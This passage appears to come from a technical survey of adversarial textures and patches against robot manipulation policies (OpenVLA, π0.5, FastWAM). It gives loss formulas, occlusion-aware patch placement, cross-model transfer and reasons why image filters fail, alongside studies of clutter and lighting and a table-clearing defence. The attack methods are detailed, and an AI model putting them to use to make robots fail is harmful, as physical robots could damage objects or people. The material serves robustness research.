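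The physical test used a Franka arm and 3D-printed objects, with 100 trials per task. For this setting, the attackers optimized the texture with expectation over transformation (EOT), varying the object's pose, viewpoint, distance, brightness, contrast and blur. They then shifted positions slightly and measured how often the robot failed.

| Attack on the Franka arm | Failure rate across position offsets |
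|---|---|
| Painted object | 66.8–67.6% |
| Flat patch | 40.8–50.8% |
| Flat patch with EOT | 49.8–56.6% |

All six figures are multiples of 0.2%, which is consistent with averages over five tasks with 100 trials each. With 500 trials per figure, the ten-point gap between the worst result for the painted objects and the best one for patches is too large to be chance. The plain patch's failure rate is also close to the 43% measured in the UR10e test, although the robots and tasks differed. These are raw failure rates, so they include any failures that would have occurred with an unpainted print.

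This setup does not test two of the harder conditions. The robot had one camera, so the attack never had to work from two views at once. The attackers also made the objects themselves, so the physical shape matched the digital mesh and the pattern sat where the optimization had placed it. To paint a bowl from someone's kitchen, they would have to scan it first and then align the pattern by hand on its curved surface.

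### Why JPEG and blur barely help

The simplest countermeasure is to filter every camera image before the policy receives it. Chen and colleagues tried compressing the images as JPEGs, adding noise, applying a median blur (which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood) and reducing the number of colour levels. The failure rate stayed between 86.6% and 87.3%, almost the same as without a filter.

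This is the opposite of what happened to DRIFT's small gripper patch, which strong JPEG compression largely stopped on three of the four suites. The most likely explanation is the scale of the pattern. JPEG splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine waves, and rounds off the fine ones most heavily. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on world models for continuous control, also explains that JPEG and median filters sometimes work because they remove fine patterns and keep the broad structure that the controller needs. A texture that blends smoothly from vertex to vertex is itself broad structure, so the filters keep it too.

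The natural-looking patches of Han and colleagues fit this pattern, since a diffusion model tends to produce shapes and shading rather than pixel noise. At a JPEG quality of 10, which visibly degrades a photograph, their attack still made OpenVLA fail in 90% of rollouts and π0-FAST in all of them. Adding noise or reducing the number of colour levels left the failure rate at 98% to 100%. Nobody has isolated smoothness as the cause, but comparing Tex3D's pixel textures with its per-vertex textures under the same filters would do so.

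A second problem with filters is that the attacker can include them in the optimization. *ARB4WM* finds that attackers recover more of their effectiveness against JPEG and median filters than against random noise, because a fixed calculation is easier to model. Filtering can also lower the robot's success rate when no patch is present. In the DRIFT tests, that rate ranged from 71% to 100% across compression settings.

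### One texture for ten tasks

According to Dai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *UniTexture*, Tex3D optimizes a new texture for each task. An attacker who paints a bowl in advance may not know what the robot's owner will ask for. UniTexture looks for a single texture that works whichever of ten instructions the robot receives:

$$T^*=\arg\min_{T}\;\mathbb{E}_{n}\;\mathbb{E}_{(o,\ell)\sim D_n}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\pi(\tilde o(T),\ell),\,a^*\big)\Big].$$

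Each update draws frames $o$ and instructions $\ell$ from demonstrations $D_n$ of tasks $n$, balanced so that no task dominates, and pastes the repainted object into the frames to make $\tilde o(T)$. This extends EOT from viewpoints to tasks. Before the optimization starts, the attackers adjust the second renderer's lights and materials until the original object looks as it does in the simulator, then freeze those settings. Otherwise the optimization might produce a texture that relies on differences between the renderers.

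The target action $a^*$ is to move up at full speed in all ten tasks. Sharing one target probably accounts for much of the attack's effect, because a loss that pushed each action away from the correct one would push in different directions for different tasks.

For OpenVLA, the loss makes the token for "up" more likely. For π0.5, the attackers take a demonstrated action chunk, overwrite its vertical component with the target to get $A^*$, and mix it with noise $\varepsilon$ as in training to get $A^\tau$. The texture then minimizes

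$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big[v_\theta(A^\tau,\tilde o,\ell)_{h,z}-(A^*-\varepsilon)_{h,z}\Big]^2,$$

where $H$ is the length of the chunk and $z$ marks the vertical component. This is DP-Attacker's targeted shortcut carried over to flow matching.

Dai and colleagues optimized separate textures for a plate and a bowl that appear in every task of the Spatial and Goal suites. The table gives success rates over 100 rollouts. The original texture went through the same renderer as the others, and the noise replaced the object's whole surface.

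| Policy and suite | Object | Original texture | Noise texture | UniTexture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | Plate | 80% | 80% | 53% |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | Bowl | 77% | 53% | 25% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | Plate | 77% | 67% | 58% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | Bowl | 78% | 62% | 29% |
| π0.5, Spatial | Plate | 100% | 97% | 33% |
| π0.5, Spatial | Bowl | 99% | 98% | 40% |
| π0.5, Goal | Plate | 96% | 97% | 77% |
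| π0.5, Goal | Bowl | 95% | 95% | 72% |

The mean success rate falls from 90.0% on the simulator's own images to 48.4%. The π0.5 results are the most convincing because noise has almost no effect on that model. With OpenVLA, covering the bowl in noise produces nearly half the drop on Spatial, and the difference between the optimized texture and noise on the plate in Goal could be due to chance.

That casts some doubt on the noise control in Tex3D, which raised OpenVLA's failures on Spatial by only 9 points. A full coat of noise on the bowl raised its failures by 24 points, so the milder control understates how much an unfamiliar surface can harm this model. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *DMT-Attack*, which used rollouts to search for natural-looking tabletop textures. Random textures of this kind spoiled about 32% of the episodes that OpenVLA-OFT would otherwise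 have solved and about 8% of π0.5's, while the selected textures spoiled 70% and 46%.

The plate results also show that an attacker does not always need to paint the object the robot grasps. In the Spatial suite, the robot picks up the bowl and puts it on the plate, yet painting the plate hurt π0.5's performance at least as much as painting the bowl. OpenVLA was much more sensitive to the painted bowl. An attack on π0.5 seems to work as long as the task requires looking at the painted object.

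#### Steering and mere disruption

At every prediction, Dai and colleagues also ran the policy on a clean image of the same state. The difference between the two actions is the texture's effect. On Spatial, the texture pushed π0.5's vertical command upward by 0.11 with the plate and 0.18 with the bowl, on a scale where the target was 1. This push is modest, since the policy's average command in clean rollouts was about 0.2 downward. In one failed rollout, the arm alternated between rising under the texture's influence and coming back down as the closed loop corrected it, and never settled long enough to finish.

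OpenVLA behaved differently. The painted bowl did the most damage on Spatial, but it shifted the vertical command slightly down, so the texture disrupted the policy without steering it.

The effect depends heavily on the direction in which the texture pushes the robot. On π0.5 with the painted plate, the success rate was 33% for "up", 91% for "down", and 38% to 68% for the four horizontal directions. Dai and colleagues explain that an upward push keeps the gripper away from the table, whereas a downward push often matches the robot's intended motion. But the "down" texture also shifted the actions by only 0.03, so it may have been harmless mainly because it was weak.

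#### Reuse on other tasks and models

Textures optimized on one suite also lowered success rates on the other, though often by less. On Spatial, π0.5 succeeded 78% of the time with the plate texture optimized on Goal, compared with 33% with the one optimized on Spatial. OpenVLA's success rate fell to 24% with the bowl texture from Goal, as low as with the one from Spatial.

UniTexture's textures transferred between models in only one direction. Those made on π0.5 cut OpenVLA's success rate to between 26% and 61%, but those made on OpenVLA left π0.5 at 92% to 97%. This conflicts with Tex3D, whose OpenVLA textures made π0.5 fail in about 32% of rollouts on the same two suites. UniTexture lets every pixel vary freely, whereas Chen and colleagues used per-vertex colours to improve transfer, so their smoother textures could explain the difference. The separate texture for each task or the fixed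 upward target could also explain it. Dai and colleagues did not run Tex3D as a baseline.

UniTexture was tested only in simulation, and the repainted object was pasted into the policy's images with the same renderer used for the optimization. It has therefore not been tested with a different renderer or with real paint. Its training frames also come from successful demonstrations, so the optimization never included the positions to which the texture drives the arm.

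## Where a patch lies and what hides it

The effect of a flat patch depends on where it lies and what passes in front of it, whereas a repainted bowl is always where the robot has to look. The Object-Associated Patch Attack (OAPA), which *One Patch, Many Policies* introduced in November 2026, deals with both placement and occlusion. Yiqian Liu and colleagues place a simulated 25 cm square patch under an object that the robot must move, and compute for every camera pixel whether the arm or an object hides the patch there.

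### One patch seen by two cameras

The patch is a grid of 50 by 50 colours, so each cell is 5 mm wide. To find where it appears in an image, the attackers start from its four corners $u_i$, measured from its centre, and compute for each camera $v$

$$X_i = T\,R(\alpha)\,u_i,\qquad x_{v,i}=\mathrm{proj}\big(P_v(s)\,X_i\big).$$

$T$ places the patch on the table, and $R(\alpha)$ rotates it about its centre by a random angle. $P_v(s)$ is the camera's projection matrix in scene state $s$, and proj applies perspective. The four projected corners determine a homography, which fills in the colours between them. Both images therefore show the same patch from two viewpoints, whereas Xu and colleagues used a separate patch for each view.

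The next step decides which pixels the patch may change. The simulator supplies the distance $z_{s,v}(x)$ from the camera to whatever it sees at pixel $x$ in the unaltered scene. The attackers compare it with the distance $z_{p,v}(x)$ to the patch at the same pixel:

$$M_v(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } z_{p,v}(x)\le z_{s,v}(x)+\delta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The pixel takes the patch's colour where the mask is 1 and keeps its original colour where the mask is 0 because something stands in front of the patch. The small tolerance $\delta$ prevents rounding errors from making parts of the patch vanish, since the patch lies directly on the table and the two distances are almost equal.

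Suppose the fixed camera looks straight down from 1 m above the table, and $\delta$ is 5 mm. Where nothing covers the patch, both distances are 1.00 m, so the condition holds and the patch is visible. Then an 8 cm wide link of the arm passes over the patch, 0.70 m from the camera. At the pixels where the link covers the patch, the condition fails because 1.00 is greater than $0.70+0.005=0.705$, so those pixels keep the link's colour. Because the link is closer to the camera than the patch, it hides a strip $8\times1.00/0.70\approx11.4$ cm wide, or 46% of the patch.

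At the same moment, the wrist camera may see nearly all of the patch. If that camera is 30 cm above the table, a 2 cm wide finger 10 cm in front of the lens hides a strip of the table 6 cm wide. The link is behind the camera, so it doesn't block the view. The arm can therefore hide half of the patch from the other camera and a quarter or less from the wrist camera.

The mask doesn't depend on the patch's colours, so gradients pass through the visible pixels as usual, and a hidden cell receives no gradient from that camera in that frame. Over thousands of frames, this should discourage patterns that work only when the whole patch is in view.

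The model of occlusion has two gaps. It changes the brightness and contrast of the whole patch uniformly, so during optimization the arm can hide the patch but never casts a shadow on it. The frames also come from successful demonstrations, so they don't show how the arm covers the patch once the attack has changed the arm's path. The tests cover this second case because the simulator renders the patch as a flat surface in the scene, wherever the arm is.

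### Patches that lie on top of everything

Most earlier attackers pasted the patch over the finished image. *DRIFT* overwrites one square of the wrist camera's image, and Xiaofei Wang and colleagues superimpose their simulated patch on a fixed region of every frame. *When Robots Obey the Patch* rotates and skews its patch before pasting it, and chooses positions where it won't cover objects. But its pasting formula has no depth test, so the patch would cover an arm crossing one of those positions. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a plain binary mask.

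In the clearest case, *TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pastes an 81-by-81-pixel patch into the upper left corner of the fixed camera's view. The patch covers about 13% of that view and never moves or shrinks.

Such a patch has unfair advantages because it is always fully visible to the policy and can cover parts of the arm that a sheet of paper on a table could not. These advantages matter less for DRIFT's patch, which is meant to sit on the gripper.

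### Pushing the action tokens apart

The attackers optimize OAPA's patch on one policy, the world action model FastWAM. Its action network ends with 32 lists of numbers, called hidden tokens, from which a last step reads out a chunk of 32 actions. Let $H_c$ be these tokens for the clean images and $H_p$ the tokens for the patched ones, with the same instruction, joint readings and starting noise. The attackers maximize the difference between them, measured in one of two ways:

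$$D_R=\frac{\mathrm{rms}(H_p-H_c)}{\mathrm{rms}(H_c)},\qquad D_C=1-\cos(H_p,H_c).$$

Here rms is the root mean square over all the numbers. The two measures treat length differently, and each produces its own patch. If a patch doubles every number in the tokens, $D_R$ is 1 but $D_C$ is 0, because the direction hasn't changed. If the patch turns the tokens by 60 degrees and keeps their length, $D_R$ is again 1 and $D_C$ is 0.5.

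Neither loss targets a specific wrong action. This matters when one patch has to disrupt ten tasks, because a motion that ruins one task may be correct in another, as with Dai and colleagues' "down" texture. OAPA only optimizes the patch to make the network's last internal state differ from what it would have been without the patch.

The link to the robot's motion is indirect, though. For small changes, the actions shift by roughly $J\,\Delta h$, where $\Delta h$ is the change in the tokens and $J$ describes how the final readout responds to it. A patch could in principle score highly by changing the tokens in directions that don't affect the readout, and only rollouts can rule that out.

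Each of the 8,000 updates uses one frame from each of the ten tasks in LIBERO's Long suite, with the patch under the first movable object that the instruction mentions. The optimization does not use the other three suites.

### One source policy and four unseen ones

The table shows average success over the four suites, with 400 rollouts per entry. LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are world action models like FastWAM. The attackers optimized every patch on FastWAM and used nothing from the other four policies. They adapted the older attacks to FastWAM and used the same training data, patch size and patch position under the object.

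| Policy | No patch | Random patch | TAPDreamer | UPA-RFAS | DRIFT | OAPA, $D_R$ | OAPA, $D_C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (source) | 95.5% | 62.25% | 41.5% | 48.75% | 40.75% | 35.25% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.25% | 88.5% | 81.0% | 56.0% | 41.75% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 82.0% | 74.5% | 45.0% | 41.25% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 84.75% | 66.25% | 55.25% | 49.25% | 50.0% |
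| π0 | 93.0% | 76.25% | 74.5% | 49.0% | 34.75% | 24.25% | 26.0% |

The random patch, which is not optimized, lowers FastWAM's score by 33 points, more than half the drop caused by the optimized patches. Comparing 95.5% with 32.5% in the first row would therefore overstate the effect of the optimized pattern by about a factor of two. The other policies lose between 7 and 17 points to the same random patch.

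Optimized patches lower success rates by 27 to 30 points more than the random patch on FastWAM, and by 37.5 to 55.5 points more on policies that weren't used to optimize them. This is unusual because attacks are normally weaker on policies they transfer to than on the source. FastWAM has fewer successes left to lose after the random patch, but this explains only part of the gap. As a share of the successes that remain under the random patch, the further loss is 43% to 48% on FastWAM and 43% to 68% on the others. The optimized patches therefore don't seem to exploit a weakness specific to FastWAM.

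The patch's effect varies more between suites than between policies. Averaged over the five policies, success with the $D_C$ patch was 11% on Long, 17% on Object, 56% on Goal and 62% on Spatial. With the random patch, it was 61%, 90%, 88% and 84%, respectively. On FastWAM's Spatial tasks, the optimized patches had no measurable effect, with success at 58% and 49%, compared with 55% for the random patch. The drop on Object may be so large because Object resembles the training suite; both include tasks in which the robot puts groceries into a basket. If so, the attack is less universal than the averages suggest.

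With 400 rollouts, differences of up to about 7 points between two patches can be chance. OAPA's lead over DRIFT's loss is clear on LaWAM and π0 and uncertain on the other three. The main text doesn't say whether the older attacks were also optimized with the depth test, so the lead could come from the loss, the modelling of occlusion, or both. Each patch also comes from one optimization run, and a second run might give a result several points higher or lower.

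The order of the columns is somewhat informative about transfer. The two losses that act closest to the robot's actions, DRIFT's on the velocity and OAPA's on the last tokens, do better than the other two on every unseen policy. Attacks on the action output are usually expected to transfer worse. Fu and colleagues, for instance, argue that such attacks overfit to one model's way of encoding actions and that attackers should target visual features instead. Their argument is about attacks on finished actions, such as OpenVLA's tokens, so OAPA's result doesn't refute it, though the result does weaken the general rule.

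### Under the object or elsewhere on the table

The researchers then moved the finished patches to three fixed places on the tabletop, as seen by the fixed camera. The table gives success rates for the $D_C$ patch, and its last column repeats the rates for the random patch under the object.

| Policy | Lower left | Centre | Lower right | Under the object | Random, under the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
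| FastWAM | 73.25% | 78.25% | 85.75% | 32.5% | 62.25% |
| LaWAM | 82.5% | 81.25% | 91.0% | 36.75% | 92.25% |
| Cosmos Policy | 82.25% | 74.75% | 90.75% | 38.75% | 86.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 87.0% | 78.0% | 85.5% | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| π0 | 77.0% | 50.5% | 82.5% | 26.0% | 76.25% |

Position matters at least as much as the pattern. A random patch under the object hurts FastWAM more than the optimized patch does anywhere else on the table. Lu and colleagues also found an effect of position with pasted patches. Random pixels in the upper left corner of the view cut FastWAM's success to 81%, while in the other three corners it stayed between 94% and 98%. A random-patch control is therefore valid only in the same position as the patch it is compared with.

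The test is flawed, however, because the attackers optimized the patch under objects and then tested it elsewhere. A patch may fail in the corner of the table because corners are poor places for an attack, or because it wasn't optimized for the corner. Lu and colleagues tested these two explanations on their own patch, and the results supported the second. When they moved the patch unchanged to the other three corners of the view, the robot's success rate rose from 0% to between 93.5% and 95%, about the same as with a random patch. When they optimized a new patch for each corner, the success rate was 0% in all four.

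That result concerns patches at fixed pixel positions, and there is no reason to expect those to work anywhere else. OAPA's patch was trained on ten tasks with random rotations and a moving camera, so it should be less tied to one spot. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues provide a cleaner test because they optimize the pattern only after choosing the position. On the Goal suite, their attention-based position gave a stronger attack than a random one. Position therefore probably does matter in itself, though its effect is smaller than OAPA's table suggests.

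### Choosing which object the robot fails to handle

In six of the Long tasks, the robot has to move two objects. For these, the researchers shifted the patch from the first object to the second without changing its colours. Over 300 rollouts on five policies, the robot completed the task 10 times with the $D_R$ patch and 7 times with the $D_C$ patch. It completed the task 33 times with DRIFT's loss and between 90 and 142 times with the other baselines.

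The robot handled the first object correctly in 253 of the 290 failed rollouts (87%) with the $D_R$ patch, and in 265 of 293 (90%) with the other patch. In the videos, most of the failures happened at the second object, where the patch lay. π0's failures were the least selective, as it handled the first object correctly in only 63% to 69% of them.

The researchers conclude that an attacker can target a particular object by choosing where to place the patch. The wrist camera's view may explain why. With a 90-degree field of view, a 25 cm patch seen face-on fills about 2% of the image from 80 cm away and 17% from 30 cm. While the robot works on the first object, the patch under the second may look small, be hidden or fall outside the frame.

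A robot that follows its instruction in order will often have finished the first half by the time it fails, whatever the cause, so this count alone doesn't show that the patch's position determines which object the attack affects. A better test would repeat the count with the patch under the first object, or with a random patch under the second, but the paper's main text reports neither. These policies complete 85% to 98% of Long tasks without a patch, so a general weakness at the second step is unlikely to explain all of the much lower success rates with one, but those rates don't show how selective the attack is.

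### Transfer through features and shared encoders

UPA-RFAS, the attack in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, is based on the idea that different VLAs represent the same picture in related ways. If a linear map connects two models' features reasonably well, a patch that pushes the first model's features far enough must also move the second's. The map fitted in the paper explained about 65% of the variation.

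Patches made on OpenVLA transferred largely within its own family of models. They cut the success rate of one version of OpenVLA-OFT from 98.25% to 5.75%, while the best older patch cut it to 41.25%. Against π0, average success fell only from 92% to 86%, and with no random patch for comparison, even that drop may be due to the patch covering part of the scene.

The attack has several further parts, including a faint perturbation that works against the patch during optimization to imitate a more robust model. These parts contributed little in a harder transfer test, where patches made on real-robot data left success at 61.5%. Removing any one of them raised success by at most 2 points, while removing the feature loss raised it to 85.75%. Patch size mattered much more than these parts, with success falling from 79.75% when the patch covered 3% of the image to 20.75% when it covered 10%.

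TAPDreamer exploits a more literal kind of sharing. Many world action models reuse the same public image encoder $E$, so Lu and colleagues attack only that. They take six frames $x_j$ from one task and maximize the average change in the encoder's output,

$$\max_p\;\frac{1}{6N}\sum_{j=1}^{6}\big\|E(x_j\text{ with }p)-E(x_j)\big\|_1,$$

where $N$ is the number of values in that output. The attackers need no policy, instruction or action.

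The pasted patch cut FastWAM's success on LIBERO from 97.65% to 0%, and two versions of DreamWAM fell to 1.45% and 1%. A patch made the same way left Motus at 10.6% on the RoboTwin benchmark. Lu and colleagues traced the effect to an attention layer inside the encoder. Less than 1% of the change the patch caused lay outside the patch's own area before that layer, compared with 71% after it. For a random patch, the share stayed below 1%. The change was also nearly the same in every scene, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 between tasks, which explains how six frames can be enough.

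In *One Patch, Many Policies*, the same loss produced a much weaker attack. With the patch under an object in the scene, FastWAM still succeeded in 41.5% of rollouts, and on the other four policies the patch lowered success by at most 4 points more than random pixels did. The two VLAs don't use FastWAM's encoder, so poor transfer to them is expected. Perspective, occlusion and the patch's changing position in the image probably weakened the attack on FastWAM itself, but no experiment tested these factors separately.

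A third idea builds on the resemblance between optimized patches and robot arms. Fu and colleagues tested a plain image of an arm, a control that earlier teams had left out, and report that it transferred better than several optimized attacks. They take this as evidence that a VLA must locate its own arm before it can plan a motion. Their attack pulls the patch's features toward those of an arm and suppresses the features of the real arm. Across 12 victim models, it caused an average failure rate of 63.7%, at least 42 percentage points higher than the existing attacks they tested. The false arm was also pasted on top of the image, whereas on a real table it would lie flat and the real arm would pass in front of it.

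### What nobody has measured

*One Patch, Many Policies* reports that printed versions of both patches disrupted a real robot, but its main text doesn't give the success rates, number of trials or type of robot. Lu and colleagues tested a patch against an SO-101 arm that had to put a banana in a bowl. Success fell from 92% to 0% with FastWAM and from 80% to 20% with DreamWAM, in 50 trials per condition. It is unclear whether they printed the patch, because their ethics statement describes all the attacks as changes to the input images.

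The effect of the arm passing over a patch has also not been measured. OAPA models this occlusion, but no experiment turns off the depth test during optimization while keeping everything else the same. That comparison would show whether modelling occlusion helps the attacker. Another experiment could render the same rollout twice, once with the patch under the arm and once on top of it, to measure how much pasting the patch over the arm overstates the attack's effect.

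Related work has not tested a patch that the robot's arm covers as it moves. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026) tests how VLAs handle scenes in which some parts hide others, but without an adversarial patch. Lee and colleagues hid part of their textured object behind other things, and Huang and colleagues printed a tablecloth on which objects can stand. In both cases, the objects covering the pattern stay where someone put them. An arm covers the patch for only a second or two at a time, often just as the gripper closes in on the object, and the patch itself may have changed the arm's path across it.

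## How much ordinary clutter and changed lighting hurt manipulation policies

Manipulation policies also fail when nobody is attacking them. A can left on the table may make a policy fail, and so may a new lamp, which changes the colours in every image. Like the random-patch control, these failures provide a baseline for judging attacks that add an object or alter the light.

### Scoring a cluttered scene

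In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 simulated scenes and scored each one for clutter. They started from feature congestion, a measure from human vision research of how much colour, contrast and orientation vary across an image at several scales. A new object stands out on a bare table, where these features vary little, but is much harder to notice among brightly coloured packages.

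A single image misses objects hidden behind others, although the arm may still hit them. Rasouli and colleagues therefore combine the scores from the robot's camera and from a view directly above the table. Neither calculation depends on which object is the target, so an object that resembles the target counts no more than one that resembles another distractor.

They generated the scenes in four steps:

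1. Start with a standard scene from SIMPLER, a simulator with backgrounds taken from real images, for one of six tasks such as lifting a Coke can or stacking cubes.
2. Scatter 1 to 12 objects from a set of 61 around the workspace, with gaps between them, leaving out any that would make the instruction ambiguous.
3. Discard the scene if more than half of the target is hidden from the robot's camera or the gripper has no room to grasp it.
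4. Sort the remaining scenes into bins by clutter score and draw equally from each bin.

The last step gives extreme scenes as much weight as common ones, so the resulting averages don't describe a typical kitchen table.

### The drop in success

All five policies in the table are VLAs. OpenVLA and Octo attempted only the tasks that matched their training data.

| Policy | Success, original scenes | Success, cluttered scenes | Success without touching a distractor |
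|---|---|---|---|
| CogACT | 74.3% | 48.0% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 71.1% | 47.0% | 9.3% |
| SpatialVLA | 58.7% | 24.0% | 8.4% |
| OpenVLA | 53.3% | 26.2% | 7.0% |
| Octo | 17.3% | 11.7% | 1.1% |

SpatialVLA lost the most, almost 35 percentage points. π0 and CogACT touched a distractor in about four fifths of their successful runs (last column). Rasouli and colleagues count even a light touch, but with so much contact, some of the failures probably come from collisions rather than visual errors.

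Success fell as distractors were added, up to about five, and then levelled off. It also fell when part of the target was hidden, with most of the loss occurring by about 20% coverage. The paper also lists separate success figures for scenes with and without a hidden target. For π0 these are 12.4% and 34.6%, which add up to its overall 47.0%, so they are shares of all scenes, not success rates within each group. The lower figure may partly reflect a smaller number of scenes with a hidden target.

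On a real UR5e arm, π0 fine-tuned on 42 distractor-free demonstrations per skill succeeded in 47% of 216 test scenes, which contained 0 to 16 distractors. Its success rate fell as the clutter score rose. Adding 45 cluttered demonstrations per skill raised success to 65%, but this also more than doubled the training data, so some of the gain may come from the additional data rather than the clutter.

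In *RoboPRO*, a later benchmark from an overlapping team, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on different sets of simulated demonstrations, each with 8,000 demonstrations, and tested it on 12 tasks. When all the training scenes were clean, the policy succeeded in 71% of clean tests and 24% of cluttered ones. When half the training scenes were cluttered, it succeeded in 78% and 50%. The harm from clutter therefore depends heavily on the training scenes, and an attack that adds an object may look strong simply because the policy was trained only on clean scenes.

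### How often the robot goes for the wrong object

Rasouli and colleagues sorted failures by whether the robot failed to reach the target, failed to grasp it, or failed afterwards. CogACT was better than π0 at reaching the target but worse at grasping it, while π0 more often failed to finish the task after grasping the target. When π0 failed to reach the target, its gripper sometimes stayed at least half a metre away, which suggests that it was heading for something else.

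In some runs the robot took a screwdriver instead of a spoon, or a can of Spam instead of a can of 7UP. Rasouli and colleagues call this confusion prevalent but don't give a rate. On the real arm, it occurred even with a single distractor.

*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested five policies in 1,000 simulated scenes with loose objects moved close to the target. The policies were trained on DROID, a large collection of real-robot demonstrations. They acted on the wrong object 30% of the time, and the best policy picked up the target in only 18% of scenes. With five or more objects nearby, every policy succeeded less than half as often as with none.

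In a sample of 200 scenes, going for the wrong object explained almost all of the drop in success as clutter increased. Blocked paths probably don't explain the drop, because Guru and colleagues kept only scenes that a motion planner with full knowledge of the scene could solve. The training data may be partly responsible, since only about 17% of the 396 DROID episodes they checked had four or more objects close to the target.

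### Why changed lighting seems to matter less

Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, seem to paint a much more reassuring picture. (They are a different team from the one that optimized the patterned ball.) They report that policies kept 90–100% success under changed lighting and lost less than 5% with new backgrounds and table textures. Their detailed results are less uniform:

| Change | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
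|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the light | 96.7% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Moving shadows | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Dim light | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Overexposure | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| New background | 85% | 70% | 25% |
| New table texture | 87.5% | 60% | 22.5% |
| Wrist camera moved | 60% | 25% | 10% |

Only π0.5 stays at 90% or above in all four lighting conditions. π0 fails completely in two of them but succeeds 70% of the time in dim light, so it can evidently do the tasks. The table has no success rates for unchanged scenes, so the claimed loss of under 5% can't be checked. The tests used just two easy tasks, putting a banana in a bowl and putting both a banana and a cube in a bowl. Across the benchmark's 120 tasks, π0.5 succeeded only 28% of the time.

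The results look so different mainly because the two studies varied different things. When Yang and colleagues added objects to the scene, success also fell for most policies. The policy matters too, since π0.5 withstood nearly every change better than π0.

Li and colleagues varied clutter and lighting on the same three VLAs. Clutter lowered success by 9 to 13 points. With changes in lighting, slight blur and small image shifts, success was 3 to 4 points higher on average, though this may be chance. Replacing the familiar obstacles with ones the policies had never seen made almost no difference.

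In one study, researchers deliberately placed obstacles in the space through which the arm had moved in a demonstration. The share of rollouts in which the robot displaced an object it should have left alone rose from 3% to between 27% and 37%.

A comparison on real arms gives the same ranking. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, trained OpenVLA-OFT in simulation and tested it on five real tasks, changing one factor at a time. The table shows results summed over the five tasks for the version trained with varied lighting, backgrounds, distractors, camera positions and table heights.

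| Change in the real scene | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 of 120 | 51% |
| Lighting | 161 of 360 | 45% |
| Different object of the same kind | 149 of 360 | 41% |
| Background | 136 of 360 | 38% |
| 2, 4 or 8 distractors | 91 of 360 | 25% |

Distractors halved the success rate even though the policy had trained with them. The 6-point drop under changed lighting could be chance.

Cameras may explain part of this difference. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, tested four policies, including Diffusion Policy and π0.5, on a real SO-101 arm. The policies succeeded in 20 of 40 rollouts when the room was lit at about 520 lux and in 19 of 40 at about 45 lux. But the average brightness of the images fell by only 3% on the front camera and 19% on the wrist camera, probably because both cameras adjusted their exposure automatically.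 The test therefore doesn't show that the policies can cope with dark images, and with 40 rollouts per condition it could have missed a 10-point drop in success rate.

A camera's automatic exposure corrects brightness but not colour. A simulator that darkens the finished image skips this correction, so it may exaggerate the effect of a dimmer lamp. *RoboLight* (2026) tested Diffusion Policy under precisely controlled light and found that changes in the light's colour lowered success more consistently than changes in its direction or intensity. *RoboLight* attributes the failures mainly to errors in locating objects. An attacker who can choose only the lighting may therefore do better with a coloured lamp than with a dimmer one.

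### Clearing the table before the robot starts

If objects on the table cause the failures, removing them should restore success. *StageCraft* (Pangaonkar, Rath and colleagues, 2026) has the robot remove them before the policy starts. The method leaves the policy unchanged and learns from a few earlier rollouts which objects can stay without causing failures.

Let $X$ be the set of distractors now on the table, and $\mathcal{S}$ the collection of distractor sets with which the policy achieved its highest observed success rate. The method keeps the largest of these sets that is fully present and removes everything else:

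$$s^*=\arg\max_{s\in\mathcal{S},\;s\subseteq X}|s|,\qquad X_{\text{remove}}=X\setminus s^*.$$

Suppose the policy did equally well on an empty table and on one with a plush toy. If the table now holds the toy and a cloth, the robot removes only the cloth. The robot always removes an object that appeared in none of the earlier rollouts.

A vision-language model identifies the objects and applies the rule to decide which to remove. A second model locates those objects, and a conventional motion planner moves them into a bin. On a real Franka arm, with one to five distractors in the scene, this raised the success rates of π0.5 and SmolVLA by an average of 40 percentage points over three tasks. Each test had only 15 rollouts.

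In a simulated cup-picking task, the method intervened more often for the policy that distractors hurt more. A SmolVLA policy trained on 50 demonstrations succeeded 78% of the time without distractors and 0% with three. The method raised that to 66% with an average of 3.1 interventions, so it usually cleared the whole table. A policy trained on 250 demonstrations succeeded 85% of the time with three distractors, and the method raised that to 98% with an average of 1.1 interventions.

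The method depends on several assumptions:

- The objects needed for the task must appear in some of the successful earlier rollouts, or the robot may remove them.
- The vision-language model must apply the rule correctly, which it did about 95% of the time in the real tests.
- The distractors must be separate objects that the arm can pick up.
- The owner must accept a delay of about 200 seconds.

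These assumptions rule out some of the attacks described earlier. The robot can't pull an adversarial tablecloth out from under the objects or remove a repainted bowl that it needs for the task. Pangaonkar and colleagues did not test adversarial patterns.

### Three ways a distractor does harm

The recovery shows that the distractors caused many of the failures, but not how, because removing an object ends every kind of harm it does at once. A distractor can cause trouble in three ways:

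- **Looking like the target.** The policy reaches for the wrong object, as with the Spam and the 7UP.
- **Hiding the target.** The camera no longer shows enough of the object for the policy to find it or judge how to grasp it.
- **Blocking the arm.** The policy may know exactly where the target is but hit something on the way.

A distractor interferes with a policy's vision only by resembling the target or hiding it. A box in the arm's path can cause a failure even when the policy's vision works perfectly, so a failure after a collision is weak evidence that the object's appearance fooled the network. To separate these effects, a researcher could repaint the distractor without changing its shape or position, so that any change in success would come from its appearance. Replacing the object with a flat photograph would keep much of its appearance while leaving the arm's path clear.

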